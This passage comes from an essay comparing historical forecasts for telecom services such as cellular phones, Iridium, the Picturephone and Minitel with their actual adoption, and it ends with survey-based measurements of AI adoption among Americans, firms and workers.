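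The forecasts made from 1983 onwards missed by far less than the one from about 1981, but they did not improve steadily as sales figures accumulated. A 1999 article in RCR Wireless News, reprinted in Hill (2020), *#TBT*, claimed that the 1993 forecasts underestimated the market "just as severely" as the early ones, many of which had expected fewer than a million subscribers in 1990. That is an exaggeration, because those early forecasts were too low by a factor of at least five and GTE's by a factor of about two.

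### Why the early forecasts were so low

Before cellular service, the number of radio channels limited the number of mobile phone users. In New York City in 1983, some 600 to 700 subscribers shared 12 channels, and the wait for a phone was ten years. The country had about 180,000 mobile phones. A forecast based on that figure reflected the shortage of channels, much as Prestel's early sales had reflected a shortage of sets.

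Cellular systems removed most of that limit. An operator divides a city into areas called cells, each with its own low-power antenna. Because the signals do not travel far, the operator can reuse the same frequencies in other cells. As a caller drives from one cell to another, computers pass the call to the new cell's antenna. When a cell fills up, the operator can split it into smaller ones. Capacity then depends mainly on how many antennas the operator is willing to pay for.

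Early equipment made it natural to think of mobile phones as car phones. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, noted in 1999 that weight and power needs had at first mostly confined mobile phones to cars. In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable model cost more than $4,000. Leinster (1984) described the whole industry as "phones in cars" in the Fortune article *Mobile phones*.

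Leinster's forecast is unusual because it states its assumption about price. Leinster predicted that the country would have nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even if costs did not fall, and thought they probably would fall. The forecast was therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess, which someone who saw only the number could easily have missed.

Sheth and Sisodia's figures show how much changed over the following decade.

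| | 1980s | Mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a handheld phone | about $4,000 | under $100, often free with a contract |
| Average monthly bill | $197 (1985) | about $70 |
| Coverage | more than 50 of the largest metropolitan areas (1985) | all 734 US markets by June 1992 |
| Personal users | 25% of phones sold (1988) | 47% of customers (1994) |

The weight of a typical phone also fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Carriers removed most of the customer's initial expense by selling phones below cost and recovering the money through service contracts. Competition helped later. Until the mid-1990s most areas had only two carriers, which often charged nearly identical prices. By 1999 more than 60 percent of Americans could choose among five.

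Some people in the industry had expected prices to fall. Martin Cooper, who developed Motorola's first portable phone, predicted in 1984 that portables would cost as little as $1,000 within five years. AT&T priced a portable at $1,099 in 1991, so Cooper was only about two years early. John Roach, who ran the electronics retailer Tandy, thought goods other than cars reached a mass market only when they cost less than $1,000. A forecaster who combined these two views in 1984 would have had good reason to expect a mass market in the 1990s.

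### AT&T buys its way back

Craig McCaw saw AT&T's projection as a reason to invest. In the early 1980s, a cellular licence cost about $4.50 for each person in its coverage area, so one licence in every American market would have cost about $1 billion. The FCC allowed two carriers in each market, so a company with half of the projected 900,000 subscribers, each paying $150 a month, would have taken in about $800 million a year. The licences looked cheap even under AT&T's low forecast, though the company would still have had to build and run the network.

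McCaw persuaded banks to accept licences as collateral, partly by using AT&T's data to project income. In 1989 the company bought LIN Broadcasting, which held licences in New York, Los Angeles and other large cities, for about $350 per person covered. By 1993 McCaw alone had more than 2 million subscribers, more than twice the number AT&T had projected for the whole country in 2000.

AT&T stopped selling cellular phones in 1987 because it found it hard to make a profit, though it kept making network equipment. When it started selling phones again in 1991, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, "We did not forecast the growth" (*AT&T Back in Cellular Arena*). In November 1992 AT&T announced plans to buy a third of McCaw for $3.8 billion, and the following August it agreed to buy the whole company. AT&T (1994) valued the completed merger at $11.5 billion. *When Media Are New* puts the overall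 cost at $16 billion, which may include some of McCaw's large debts.

### Iridium

Iridium began in the late 1980s in a Motorola group that built space systems for the government and wanted commercial work as the Cold War ended. According to a Harvard Business School case study, forecasters at the time expected 4 million cellular subscribers worldwide by 1990. The United States alone had 5 million that year, before Iridium had built its system.

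Iridium planned to connect callers directly through 66 satellites in low orbit, with no need for a local network. Because these satellites keep moving across the sky, continuous service even in one place requires most of them. A cellular company could open in one city and add antennas as customers arrived, but Iridium had to spend nearly all of its money before it had any customers. Blank (2010), an entrepreneur who writes about start-ups, counts eleven years of work before the launch and argues that the business plan was still based on the market of 1990.

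Vice President Al Gore made the ceremonial first call on Iridium's satellite phone network in November 1998. Motorola had forecast a price of about $50 a month plus $3 a minute, according to NYU Stern's *Iridium*, but American customers paid $70 a month and $4 to $8 a minute. Cellular calls had cost less than 50 cents a minute even in 1984. The Iridium phone cost about $3,000, which was less than Motorola's portable phone in 1984, but by 1998 cellular customers could get a phone for under $100. Iridium phones also did not work inside buildings.

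Doublet (1999) reported in *Global phone system on hold but not dead* that about 20,000 people had signed up for Iridium, which needed 500,000 to avoid losing money. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, and its rival ICO followed within weeks. Investors had put more than $5 billion into Iridium. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, a new company bought Iridium's assets for $25 million, and the original investors recovered less than 1 percent of their money.

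In 1998, the consensus among Wall Street media analysts was that satellite phones would have 30 million subscribers by 2006, and other well-known estimates were as high as 40 million. The actual number was about half a million, so the consensus forecast was about 60 times too high. SpaceNews later reported an estimate of about 700,000 hand-held satellite phones in use. That estimate was hard to verify, but even by that count the forecast would be more than 40 times too high.

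Roger Rusch, a consultant, expected fewer users than most forecasters did. He told Satellite Today, in *The MSS Meltdown* (1999), that the market might reach "a few million users in a few years time". He relied partly on the record of Inmarsat, an older satellite operator, and considered the lack of indoor service a serious drawback. His estimate was still several times too high, but much closer than the consensus. IJGlobal's *Crash and burn?* reported that after the bankruptcies many analysts thought the total number of users was unlikely to pass 1.5 million by 2005, and they were right.

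### How cellular growth produced both errors

Sisodia, writing in The Wall Street Journal after Iridium's collapse, called cellular's success an important reason for Iridium's failure. If satellite phones serve people whom cellular networks do not reach, a forecast that underestimates cellular will overestimate the demand for satellite phones. Suppose 100 million people will pay for a phone that works wherever they go, and a forecaster expects cellular networks to satisfy 20 million of them, leaving 80 million for satellites. If cellular networks satisfy 95 million instead, only 5 million are left. The cellular forecast is then about five times too low, and the satellite forecast is 16 times too high.

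The satellite error is larger because the satellite market includes only the people cellular networks don't satisfy. When a rival already serves most of a market, a small further improvement can take most of the remaining customers. If cellular networks went on to satisfy 98 million people in this example, their total would rise by 3 percent and the satellite market would fall by 60 percent.

CIO Insight's *How Not to Launch a Big Project* describes the general mistake as judging a product in isolation, or at one point in time, without asking how the alternatives will develop. Iridium's planners compared a satellite phone of the late 1990s with the cellular service of about 1990. AT&T's forecasters in 1981 seem to have made a similar mistake about their own product, since their forecast of 900,000 subscribers would have been plausible only if phones had stayed heavy and expensive.

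The assumption explains the original plan better than it explains the consensus of 1998. By then analysts could see that the United States had tens of millions of cellular subscribers, and Iridium's prices were public. Some may have taken their numbers from the companies' plans, which dated from a time when cellular coverage was poor. Rusch thought people in the satellite industry were ignoring unwelcome facts. Cellular growth was not the only cause of Iridium's trouble, because at $4 to $8 a minute it would have struggled even if cellular networks had grown more slowly.

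Satellite phones still had a market outside cellular coverage, among emergency workers, oil rig crews and people in remote areas. *Year-End Outcome Underscores Sustained, Robust Performance Of Critical Global Network*, a company announcement, reported that Iridium's new owners had 175,000 subscribers at the end of 2006 and had been profitable for two years. They could make money from so few customers partly because they had paid $25 million for a system that had cost more than $5 billion.

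## How wrong the telecom forecasts were, and how late adoption came

The table compares a well-known forecast for each of seven services with what happened. "Years to mass use" is the time from a service's commercial launch until about a quarter of people in the country used the same function on any device. For the Picturephone, that function is video calling. For the videotex services, it is getting information and sending messages online from home.

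| Service | Forecast (date made) | Outcome | Error ratio | Years to mass use | Main use expected | Main use found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, US | 100,000 sets by 1975 (about 1970) | about 500 at the peak | at least 200 | about 50 | face-to-face business calls | family calls and remote meetings, on other devices |
| Prestel, Britain | 1 million sets by 1984 (about 1979) | 47,000 | 21 | about 20 | households buying pages | trade information, messages |
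| Videotex, US | 9 million households by 1990 (median, 1980s) | 1 million | 9 | about 15 | news, banking, shopping | electronic mail and chat |
| Bildschirmtext, Germany | 1 million subscribers in 1985 (1981) | 38,894 | 26 | about 17 | households reading pages | banking and orders, often semi-professional |
| Minitel, France | 1 million in 1990; 30 million by 1992 (both 1980) | 5.5 million; 6.2 million | 0.2; 5 | about 10 | directory, official information | business services, chat, directory |
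| Mobile phones, US | 900,000 subscribers by 2000 (about 1981) | 109 million | 0.008 | about 15 | business calls from cars | personal and business calls anywhere |
| Satellite phones, world | 30 million by 2006 (1998) | 0.5 million | 60 | none; cellular phones met most of the need | calls outside cellular coverage | the same, for far fewer people |

The dates of mass use are approximate. Video calls became routine in 2020, but many people had tried one earlier, so a looser definition of mass use would give a delay of less than 50 years. The British and German figures are based on the assumption that internet use reached a quarter of people in about 2000.

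### Direction and size of the error

For these seven services, 24 forecasts of users or devices have a clear date and an actual figure above zero. This counts the American videotex forecasts as one, at their median. Of the 24, seventeen were too high, six were too low and one was about right. The median forecast missed by a factor of about 12, and the middle half missed by factors of 5 to 25.

Only four of the 24 forecasts came within about a factor of two of the actual figure. Two were the French telephone authority's forecasts of its own Minitel deliveries, and two were of American mobile phone use. All four were made in the launch year or later.

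Whether a forecast was too high or too low depended mostly on whether the service succeeded. All 15 forecasts for the Picturephone, Prestel, American videotex, Bildschirmtext and satellite phones were too high. Of the nine for Minitel and mobile phones, six were too low. A forecast of large sales will be too high if the service fails, so the number of overestimates mostly reflects how many of the forecasts were for services that failed.

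*When Media Are New* adds three cases. In 1983 the research firm Link Resources forecast that 1.8 million American households would subscribe to direct satellite television by 1985. The service proved too expensive to launch and had no subscribers that year. The actual figure for the 1995 screen phone forecast was also zero. Carey and Elton also compare six forecasts for high-definition television from the late 1980s. Two were much too high and one was slightly too low.

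With these three included, the forecasts were too high for seven of ten services, too low for one (mobile phones) and wrong in both directions for two (Minitel and high-definition television). Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share of services with forecasts that were too high could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because the sample is not random.

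### Services that did not take off

The seven services whose forecasts were too high were also the only ones that did not take off in the form forecasters described. A more generous count would exclude Bildschirmtext, which kept growing, Prestel, which lasted until 1994, and Iridium, whose new owners made a profit. That would leave four clear failures: the Picturephone, the American newspapers' videotex services, the satellite television plans of 1983 and screen phones. The failure rate in this sample is therefore between 40 and 70 percent, compared with an estimate of over 90 percent for new consumer products.

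Carey and Elton knew of no published forecast that predicted the failure of a new media product. If 70 percent of services fail and every forecaster predicts success, 70 percent of forecasts will be too high, even if the forecasters estimate demand for the other 30 percent perfectly.

A single product is more likely to fail than the whole class it belongs to, because a class fails only if every member does. Elton illustrates the difference with AT&T's Picturephone and video telephony in general. If five companies each launch a video telephone with an 80 percent chance of failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for each company.

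Real attempts are not independent. The Picturephone, the VideoPhone 2500 and video calling on 3G phones all depended on people caring enough about the picture, so if one failed, the next was more likely to fail too. The 67 percent is therefore too optimistic, but a forecaster can still be much more confident that a function will catch on than that any one company's version of it will.

### Delay by product and by function

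Six of the seven services eventually reached mass use if we count any product that served the same function, and the median delay was 16 years. Only two of the products themselves, Minitel and mobile phones, ever reached a quarter of people, so the median product never reached that level. Leaving Minitel aside, five forecasts in the table were too high for their service, and they were for dates two to eight years after launch.

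Video calls took about 50 years to reach mass use, and AT&T's Picturephone never did. AT&T's investors needed a forecast for the product, the Picturephone, because video calls on other companies' devices would not repay their investment. A planner judging whether video calls would reduce business travel needed a forecast for the function, video calling on any device. A forecast that doesn't specify the product or the function can seem very accurate or badly wrong, depending on which one readers assume.

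The median delay of 16 years comes from few independent observations. Prestel, Bildschirmtext and the American videotex services all gave way to the internet on home computers, so their delays are close to a single observation. Video calling is an outlier. A fair summary is a delay of 10 to 20 years, with a chance of several decades when the function depends on equipment that people have no other reason to own.

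### How quickly successful products spread

Studies of consumer durables report shorter delays, partly because they measure an earlier stage. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis defined take-off as the first year in which a product's sales growth exceeded a threshold that falls as sales rise. Sixteen kinds of product introduced after the Second World War took off six years after introduction on average, when 1.7 percent of potential buyers had the product and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the original. For products introduced before the war, the average was 18 years. Many products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100.

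At a product's launch, their statistical model predicted the year of take-off with an expected average error of 1.9 years. That figure applies only to products that did take off, so it doesn't show whether a new service will.

The 1.7 percent level is still a useful check. American mobile phones passed it by about 1990, some seven years after launch, when 5 million people, or 2 percent of the population, had one. West Germany had about 25 million homes, so Bildschirmtext needed roughly 425,000 subscribers to reach it, but had about 250,000 after seven years. Both comparisons are inexact, since the first counts people and the second includes businesses, but a forecaster in 1990 could have seen that mobile phones were on the usual schedule and Bildschirmtext was behind.

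Products that take a long time to reach the market also tend to spread slowly. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) measured the time between a durable's development and its launch. Longer gaps went with a lower coefficient of innovation (p in the Bass model) and a later sales peak, and adding the gap to the model significantly improved early forecasts. Bell Laboratories had demonstrated two-way video telephony 40 years before the Pittsburgh service opened, a gap that suggested adoption would be slow.

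Several researchers have tried to find typical parameter values for the Bass model that forecasters can use before a new product has any sales. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 applications from 15 articles. They examined how the estimates varied with the kind of innovation, the country, the version of the model and the method of fitting it. They proposed starting with the pooled estimates and adjusting them as the new product's sales data arrive.

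Pooling doesn't remove much uncertainty about timing. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.5 for q, the coefficient of imitation. In the continuous version of the model, new adoption peaks ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch. That is about five years with p at 0.03 and q at 0.5, and about 17 years with p at 0.0007 and q at 0.38. Both pairs of values are reasonable averages for products that succeeded.

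A Bass model fitted to early sales of a successful product also tends to underestimate its market. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations and found that the estimated market rose by roughly 5 percent with each 10 percent rise in the number of adopters so far. If that pattern held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated market would grow by about 40 percent. That error is far smaller than the factor of 120 for American mobile phones.

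Diffusion has also become faster. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* studied 31 consumer durables and estimated how long each took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual adoption ceiling. The time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980. The study omits products that never reached 5 percent, so it measures only how fast successful products spread.

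International comparisons show the same acceleration over a longer period. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. The 45-year average runs from invention to a technology's arrival in a country, whereas the 16-year median above runs from commercial launch to mass use.

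In the newest assessment, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They inferred when each technology arrived from the shape of its growth curve in each country, and kept the 57 percent of estimates that were plausible and precise. The average lag was 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
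|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 |

The decline is real, but the figures for the newest networks exaggerate it. For 3G and 4G, Fink and colleagues measured deployment, counting everyone a network covered whether or not they used it. *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a later article by the same researchers, says that 4G "spread globally in just 2 years", which readers will probably take to mean use. Two years is also a poor guide to how soon people will take up an unfamiliar service, because mobile operators already had customers, masts and shops when they installed 4G.

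Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. For technologies invented before 1990, the adoption lag between the two groups shrank over time, while the gap in intensity of use grew.

### Expected and actual uses

Eight services had enough users to compare their main use with the one forecasters expected: the seven in the table and high-definition television. The main use was clearly different for Prestel, American videotex, mobile phones and high-definition television, and partly different for the Picturephone, Bildschirmtext and Minitel. Only satellite phones were used mainly as their promoters had planned. The forecasts were therefore wrong about the main use of four to seven of the eight services, depending on whether the partial differences count. Most of these mismatches would disappear if the uses were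 described broadly enough, for example as "talking to people".

Earlier inventors also misjudged how people would use their inventions. Alexander Graham Bell thought people would use the telephone to listen to concerts and sermons. Thomas Edison first sold the phonograph as a dictation machine, and he still considered recording important when he offered it to the public. The Victor company won the market with a simpler player and many recorded songs. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay, concludes that in many cases, perhaps most, people use a technology very differently from how its inventors intended.

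Forecasters often misjudge who will supply the content. Elton divides communication services into those whose users create the content, like the telephone, and those whose users receive it from others, like broadcast television. Videotex operators expected to sell published pages, but users wanted to write to each other. Promoters designed videoconferencing for meetings between users, but it first became established as business television, in which a company broadcasts to many sites at once. Because the mistakes go in both directions, a forecaster can't correct for them by always assuming that users will want to create the content.

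Forecasters also tend to assume that a new service will replace an old one. Supporters and opponents of the railways both expected them to replace horses, but the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, because passengers and goods still had to get to the station. For about two centuries, people have predicted that communication would replace travel, but the two have generally grown together. Elton found the same mistake in forecasts for videoconferencing, which counted the business trips it might replace. Much of its value came from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without key people or not at all.

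### Larger samples of forecasts

The seven telecom cases are a poor sample because they are famous, so it helps to look at work by researchers who chose their forecasts more systematically.

In *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, Klopfenstein (1989) collected the forecasting studies made for home video players from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and sorted their assumptions into correct and incorrect ones. Home video is a good case to study because it included both a success, the videocassette recorder (VCR), and a failure, the early videodisc player.

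According to *When Media Are New*, many people in 1980 expected the videodisc to beat the VCR because it had a better picture. But VCRs had already been on sale for five years, cost much less, could record television and had thousands of films available. Home video as a whole did very well, but even a forecast for VCRs could be right or wrong depending on whether it covered all VCRs or only Sony's Betamax, which lost to the rival VHS standard.

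*Megamistakes*, a book by marketing professor Steven Schnaars, covers much more ground. *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Schnaars surveyed dozens of forecasting studies by companies, magazines and research institutes, and found that about 20 percent of the forecasts were accurate. Most of the rest were badly wrong. Schnaars blamed forecasters for falling in love with the technology and not asking whether customers would gain enough to justify the price.

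One of the failures was the computerphone, a telephone combined with a personal computer. *quote dump for megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book *Megamistakes*, reports that analysts in 1984 expected a market worth $1 billion a year, which never appeared.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked a 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, considered very likely by 2000. Eight technical experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was in the top two categories.

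About 45 percent of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list were judged to have happened. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, so they were far too confident. Some items on the list were vague, and the judges disagreed about how many had happened.

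Forecasts in computing and communication were about 80 percent accurate, while those in every other field were below about 50 percent. Kay (1998) noticed the same split in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

The 1967 and telecom forecasters were answering different questions, which is why this seems to conflict with the telecom record, where most forecasts were much too high. Albright's judges asked whether something existed by 2000, at any time in 33 years, while the telecom forecasters had to predict how many people would buy it by a particular date. For example, direct broadcasting from satellites to homes was one of the four best-rated forecasts on the 1967 list, but the 1983 forecast for satellite television was 1.8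 million subscribers by 1985, and the actual number was zero.

Forecasts that give a year for a particular event succeed less often when they look further ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews a study by Fye and coworkers of such forecasts. About 38 to 39 percent of those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking further.

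Short-term forecasts for established industries, where forecasters know the market exists, are much more reliable. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80 percent of the magazine's outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction for the coming year.

### Which forecasts survive to be counted

Famous cases exaggerate the typical forecasting error because people remember forecasts that were very wrong and tend to forget a company that expected 40,000 customers and got 35,000. But the systematic studies also found that most forecasts were wrong, which suggests that selective memory explains only part of the failure rate. The studies don't provide a similar check on the size of the errors.

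The 24 telecom forecasts are ones that historians have written about, so their median error, a factor of about 12, probably overstates the error of an average forecast. Suppose that for every two of them there was one forgotten forecast that came within a factor of two. The median error would then fall from about 12 to 5. If there was one forgotten accurate forecast for each known one, the median would be about two or less.

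Many private forecasts never become public. Carey and Elton explain that when a product succeeds, nobody needs to publish the forecast, and when it fails, managers want to move on without further embarrassment. Their consulting work gave them no reason to think private forecasts were more accurate than public ones. They also knew of several studies that sponsors had suppressed because the forecasts were conservative. For products that went on to fail, the suppressed forecasts would have been among the more accurate ones.

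Selection also affects the evidence that forecasters start with. The historical analogy method applies the early growth rates of past products to a new one. Elton notes that this can give only an upper limit, since the past products all succeeded. Roger Hough, who developed the method in about 1969, found that annual growth in his American examples was at least 200 percent in the first or second year. Prestel grew by less than 50 percent in 1980, its first full year. A shortage of adapted television sets held it back, but a forecast by analogy would still have been far too high.

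### Who pays for forecasts

Many published forecasts come from consulting firms that sell the same report to many companies. According to *When Media Are New*, these firms put the main numbers in press releases but usually withhold the full report from journalists, who therefore can't check its assumptions. A dramatic number gets the firm into the newspapers and brings in enquiries, some of which lead to consulting work.

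A forecast for a single client has a different problem, because the client is usually promoting the product and needs money from a board or outside investors. Elton asks whether a manager in that position would tell superiors that a project had a 40 percent chance of success but was still worth the risk. Promoters who need partners have another reason to be optimistic, as the German post office did with Bildschirmtext. Bad forecasters also face little punishment, because by the time anyone can check a forecast, the forecaster has often changed jobs and the client has forgotten which firm supplied it.

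Governments can create the same pressures. In the late 1970s Canada's Department of Communications was promoting its own videotex system, Telidon, with a budget of about $9 million over four years. It also commissioned a study of how to forecast demand for such services. The resulting report, Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), warned that a "striking number" of new telecommunications services had failed after field trials, and that opinion surveys had a poor record with new products. Consultants can give a sponsor unwelcome advice, then, though it may have been easier here because the department had asked for methods and not a sales figure.

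These incentives could explain the 17 forecasts that were too high, but a forecaster with nothing to gain would also be too high most of the time if most services failed and the forecast ignored the chance of failure. Roger Rusch, the consultant who warned that the satellite phone industry was ignoring unwelcome facts, still expected several times more users than it got.

Promoters' optimism cannot explain the underestimates. AT&T was developing cellular service when it used the figure of 900,000, so an inflated forecast would have suited it better. There is no evidence that AT&T deliberately played down cellular service to protect its existing network, though a large telephone company might have reason to, and it later paid billions to return to the business. The low French forecasts of 1980 came mainly from doubt that the government would approve the free terminals.

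The forecasting methods are a better explanation. Carey and Elton think the analysts behind the mobile phone forecast saw the phone mainly as a tool for emergency calls. They also describe a common technique of assuming that a new product will win a share of an existing market. Videotex forecasters started with what consumers spent on gathering information, and the result was too high because the service won almost none of that market. For mobile phones in developing countries, the starting point would have been the number of landlines, which is too low because most new customers had never had a telephone.

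Dividing every forecast by a standard factor to correct for this record would improve the average forecast for a service that fails but make the forecast for a successful one much worse. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 American subscribers in 2000, divided by the median error of 12, would have become 75,000, which is more than 1,400 times too low instead of about 120.

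## What was forecast for AI adoption, and what has been measured

Companies and consultants have been forecasting the spread of AI products since the 1980s, and the target dates of some forecasts have passed. Forecasts for driverless cars and for shopping by voice were far too high, as they had been for the Picturephone and Prestel. OpenAI's own staff underestimated ChatGPT's first-week use by a factor of at least ten. Later forecasts have mostly covered only a few years and have been more accurate. They are harder to score than the telecom forecasts because American AI use in 2026 can be put at 6 percent, counting hours of work, or 75 percent, counting adults who have ever tried it.

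### Expert systems, driverless cars and voice shopping

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to jobs such as diagnosing faults. According to Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But when the business researcher T. Grandon Gill traced commercial expert systems built in the early and mid-1980s, he found that companies were still actively using only about a third of them in 1992. Systems fell out of use mainly because staff had not accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical failure. Someone who correctly forecast sales for 1988 could still have been badly wrong about use in 1992.

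In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers without a driver) on the road the following year. He expected a software update to convert cars that customers already owned. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix that October, but with no more than a few hundred cars. Musk's forecast was more than a thousand times too high even if it is taken to cover any company's robotaxis. In November 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas, one for every 400 that Musk had forecast for 2020.

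In a well-known 2015 forecast, the research arm of the news site Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. It counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver. Many ordinary cars could do that on a motorway by 2020, so the forecast may not have been far off by that definition. Readers who saw only the headline would have expected cars that needed no driver.

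Voice shopping means buying things by speaking to a device such as Amazon's Echo. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that it would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion in 2022. Spread over 100 million devices, $40 billion would be $400 a year for each one. Later in 2018 the news site The Information reported that only about 2 percent of owners of devices with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had bought anything by voice that year, and about nine in ten of those buyers had not done so again. Amazon does not publish its voice sales, so we can't calculate an error ratio for the forecast.

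### From a million users to a billion

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Atlantic later reported that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people signed up in five days, more than ten times the highest guess. The bets were informal, but the employees knew the product better than any outside consultant could have.

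The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was aiming for a billion users within a year, and in October 2025 the company announced that it had 800 million weekly users. More than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who have surveyed Americans about generative AI since 2024, compared its early spread with that of the personal computer and the internet. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, overall adoption of generative AI was faster than either, while adoption at work was about as fast as the computer's. The telecom services, or later products that did the same job, took a median of 16 years to reach a quarter of the population, while generative AI took less than two. Counting from ChatGPT's release makes generative AI's adoption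 look slightly faster, because similar but less convenient tools already existed, but its lead over the telecom services is too large for that to matter much.

The most recent American figure comes from a trade association for technology companies, which has an interest in high numbers. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reported in November that 75 percent of adults had used generative AI, up from 45 percent two years earlier, and that 30 percent used it every day. The 75 percent includes people who have since stopped, so the daily figure is a better guide to how many people depend on it.

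Weekly use should fall between those two, but pollsters disagree about where. Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, found in March that 50 percent of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put weekly use of what it called AI platforms at 65 percent in May. Weekly use is unlikely to have grown by 15 points in two months. The word "platform" may have reminded people of assistants inside apps they already used, such as Meta AI, and the two firms drew different samples.

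Even one pollster's figures may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes changes to the questions for its October wave. Respondents now answer about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the scale for days of use stops at "5 or more". Ipsos also lists a fictitious service and removes anyone who claims to use it. Epoch AI warns that the new wording may affect what people report, so a small change between July and October would be weak evidence that usage had changed.

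### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI by the middle of the year, and about that share were. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share using AI at 18 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, under the new wording.

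The share therefore doubled in about half a year, but most of the increase probably came from the change in the question's wording. Over the following months, with the wording fixed, the share rose by only about three points, to just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If real growth was similar in the second half of 2025, it explains about three of the nine points. Poleg, who charts the survey up to late August 2026, keeps the two versions separate for this reason. A mid-2025 forecast that 18 percent of firms would use AI by the new year would have been exactly right under the new question and probably about 50 percent too high under the old one.

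Firm size affects measured adoption as much as wording does. Most American firms are very small, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports higher use among larger ones. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the working paper's figure from 18 percent to 32 percent. The 32 percent is the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

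Senior executives report much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms were actively using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. An executive can truthfully say that a firm uses AI when its managers use a chatbot for a few minutes a day.

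The Census figure probably misses some use of AI at work. If 32 percent of employees work at firms that report using AI, no more than 32 percent can be using it at those firms. Yet around 40 percent of American workers said in surveys at the time that they used generative AI for their jobs. Some of the difference comes from government staff and the self-employed, whom the business survey does not cover. The rest probably comes from people who use AI at firms whose managers don't know about it or don't count it.

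Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 and 7.7 percent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. National rates ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. The EU average is almost the same as the American figure, but Eurostat counts only enterprises with at least ten people, while the American survey includes the smallest employers, which use AI less. A like-for-like comparison would therefore probably put American firms ahead. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists the industries Eurostat covers, which exclude finance, education and health care.

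### Workers and hours

Surveys of American workers differ mainly in how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup uses a scale from daily to never, and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports Gallup's results for early 2026. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds figures from the same survey on use in the past week and on hours. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, count only people who use AI for work at least once a month, which leaves out the 10 percent of workers who have tried it once or twice. Pew Research Center asks only about chatbots in *Americans and AI* (2026).

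| What counts as use | Period | Share of American workers |
|---|---|---|
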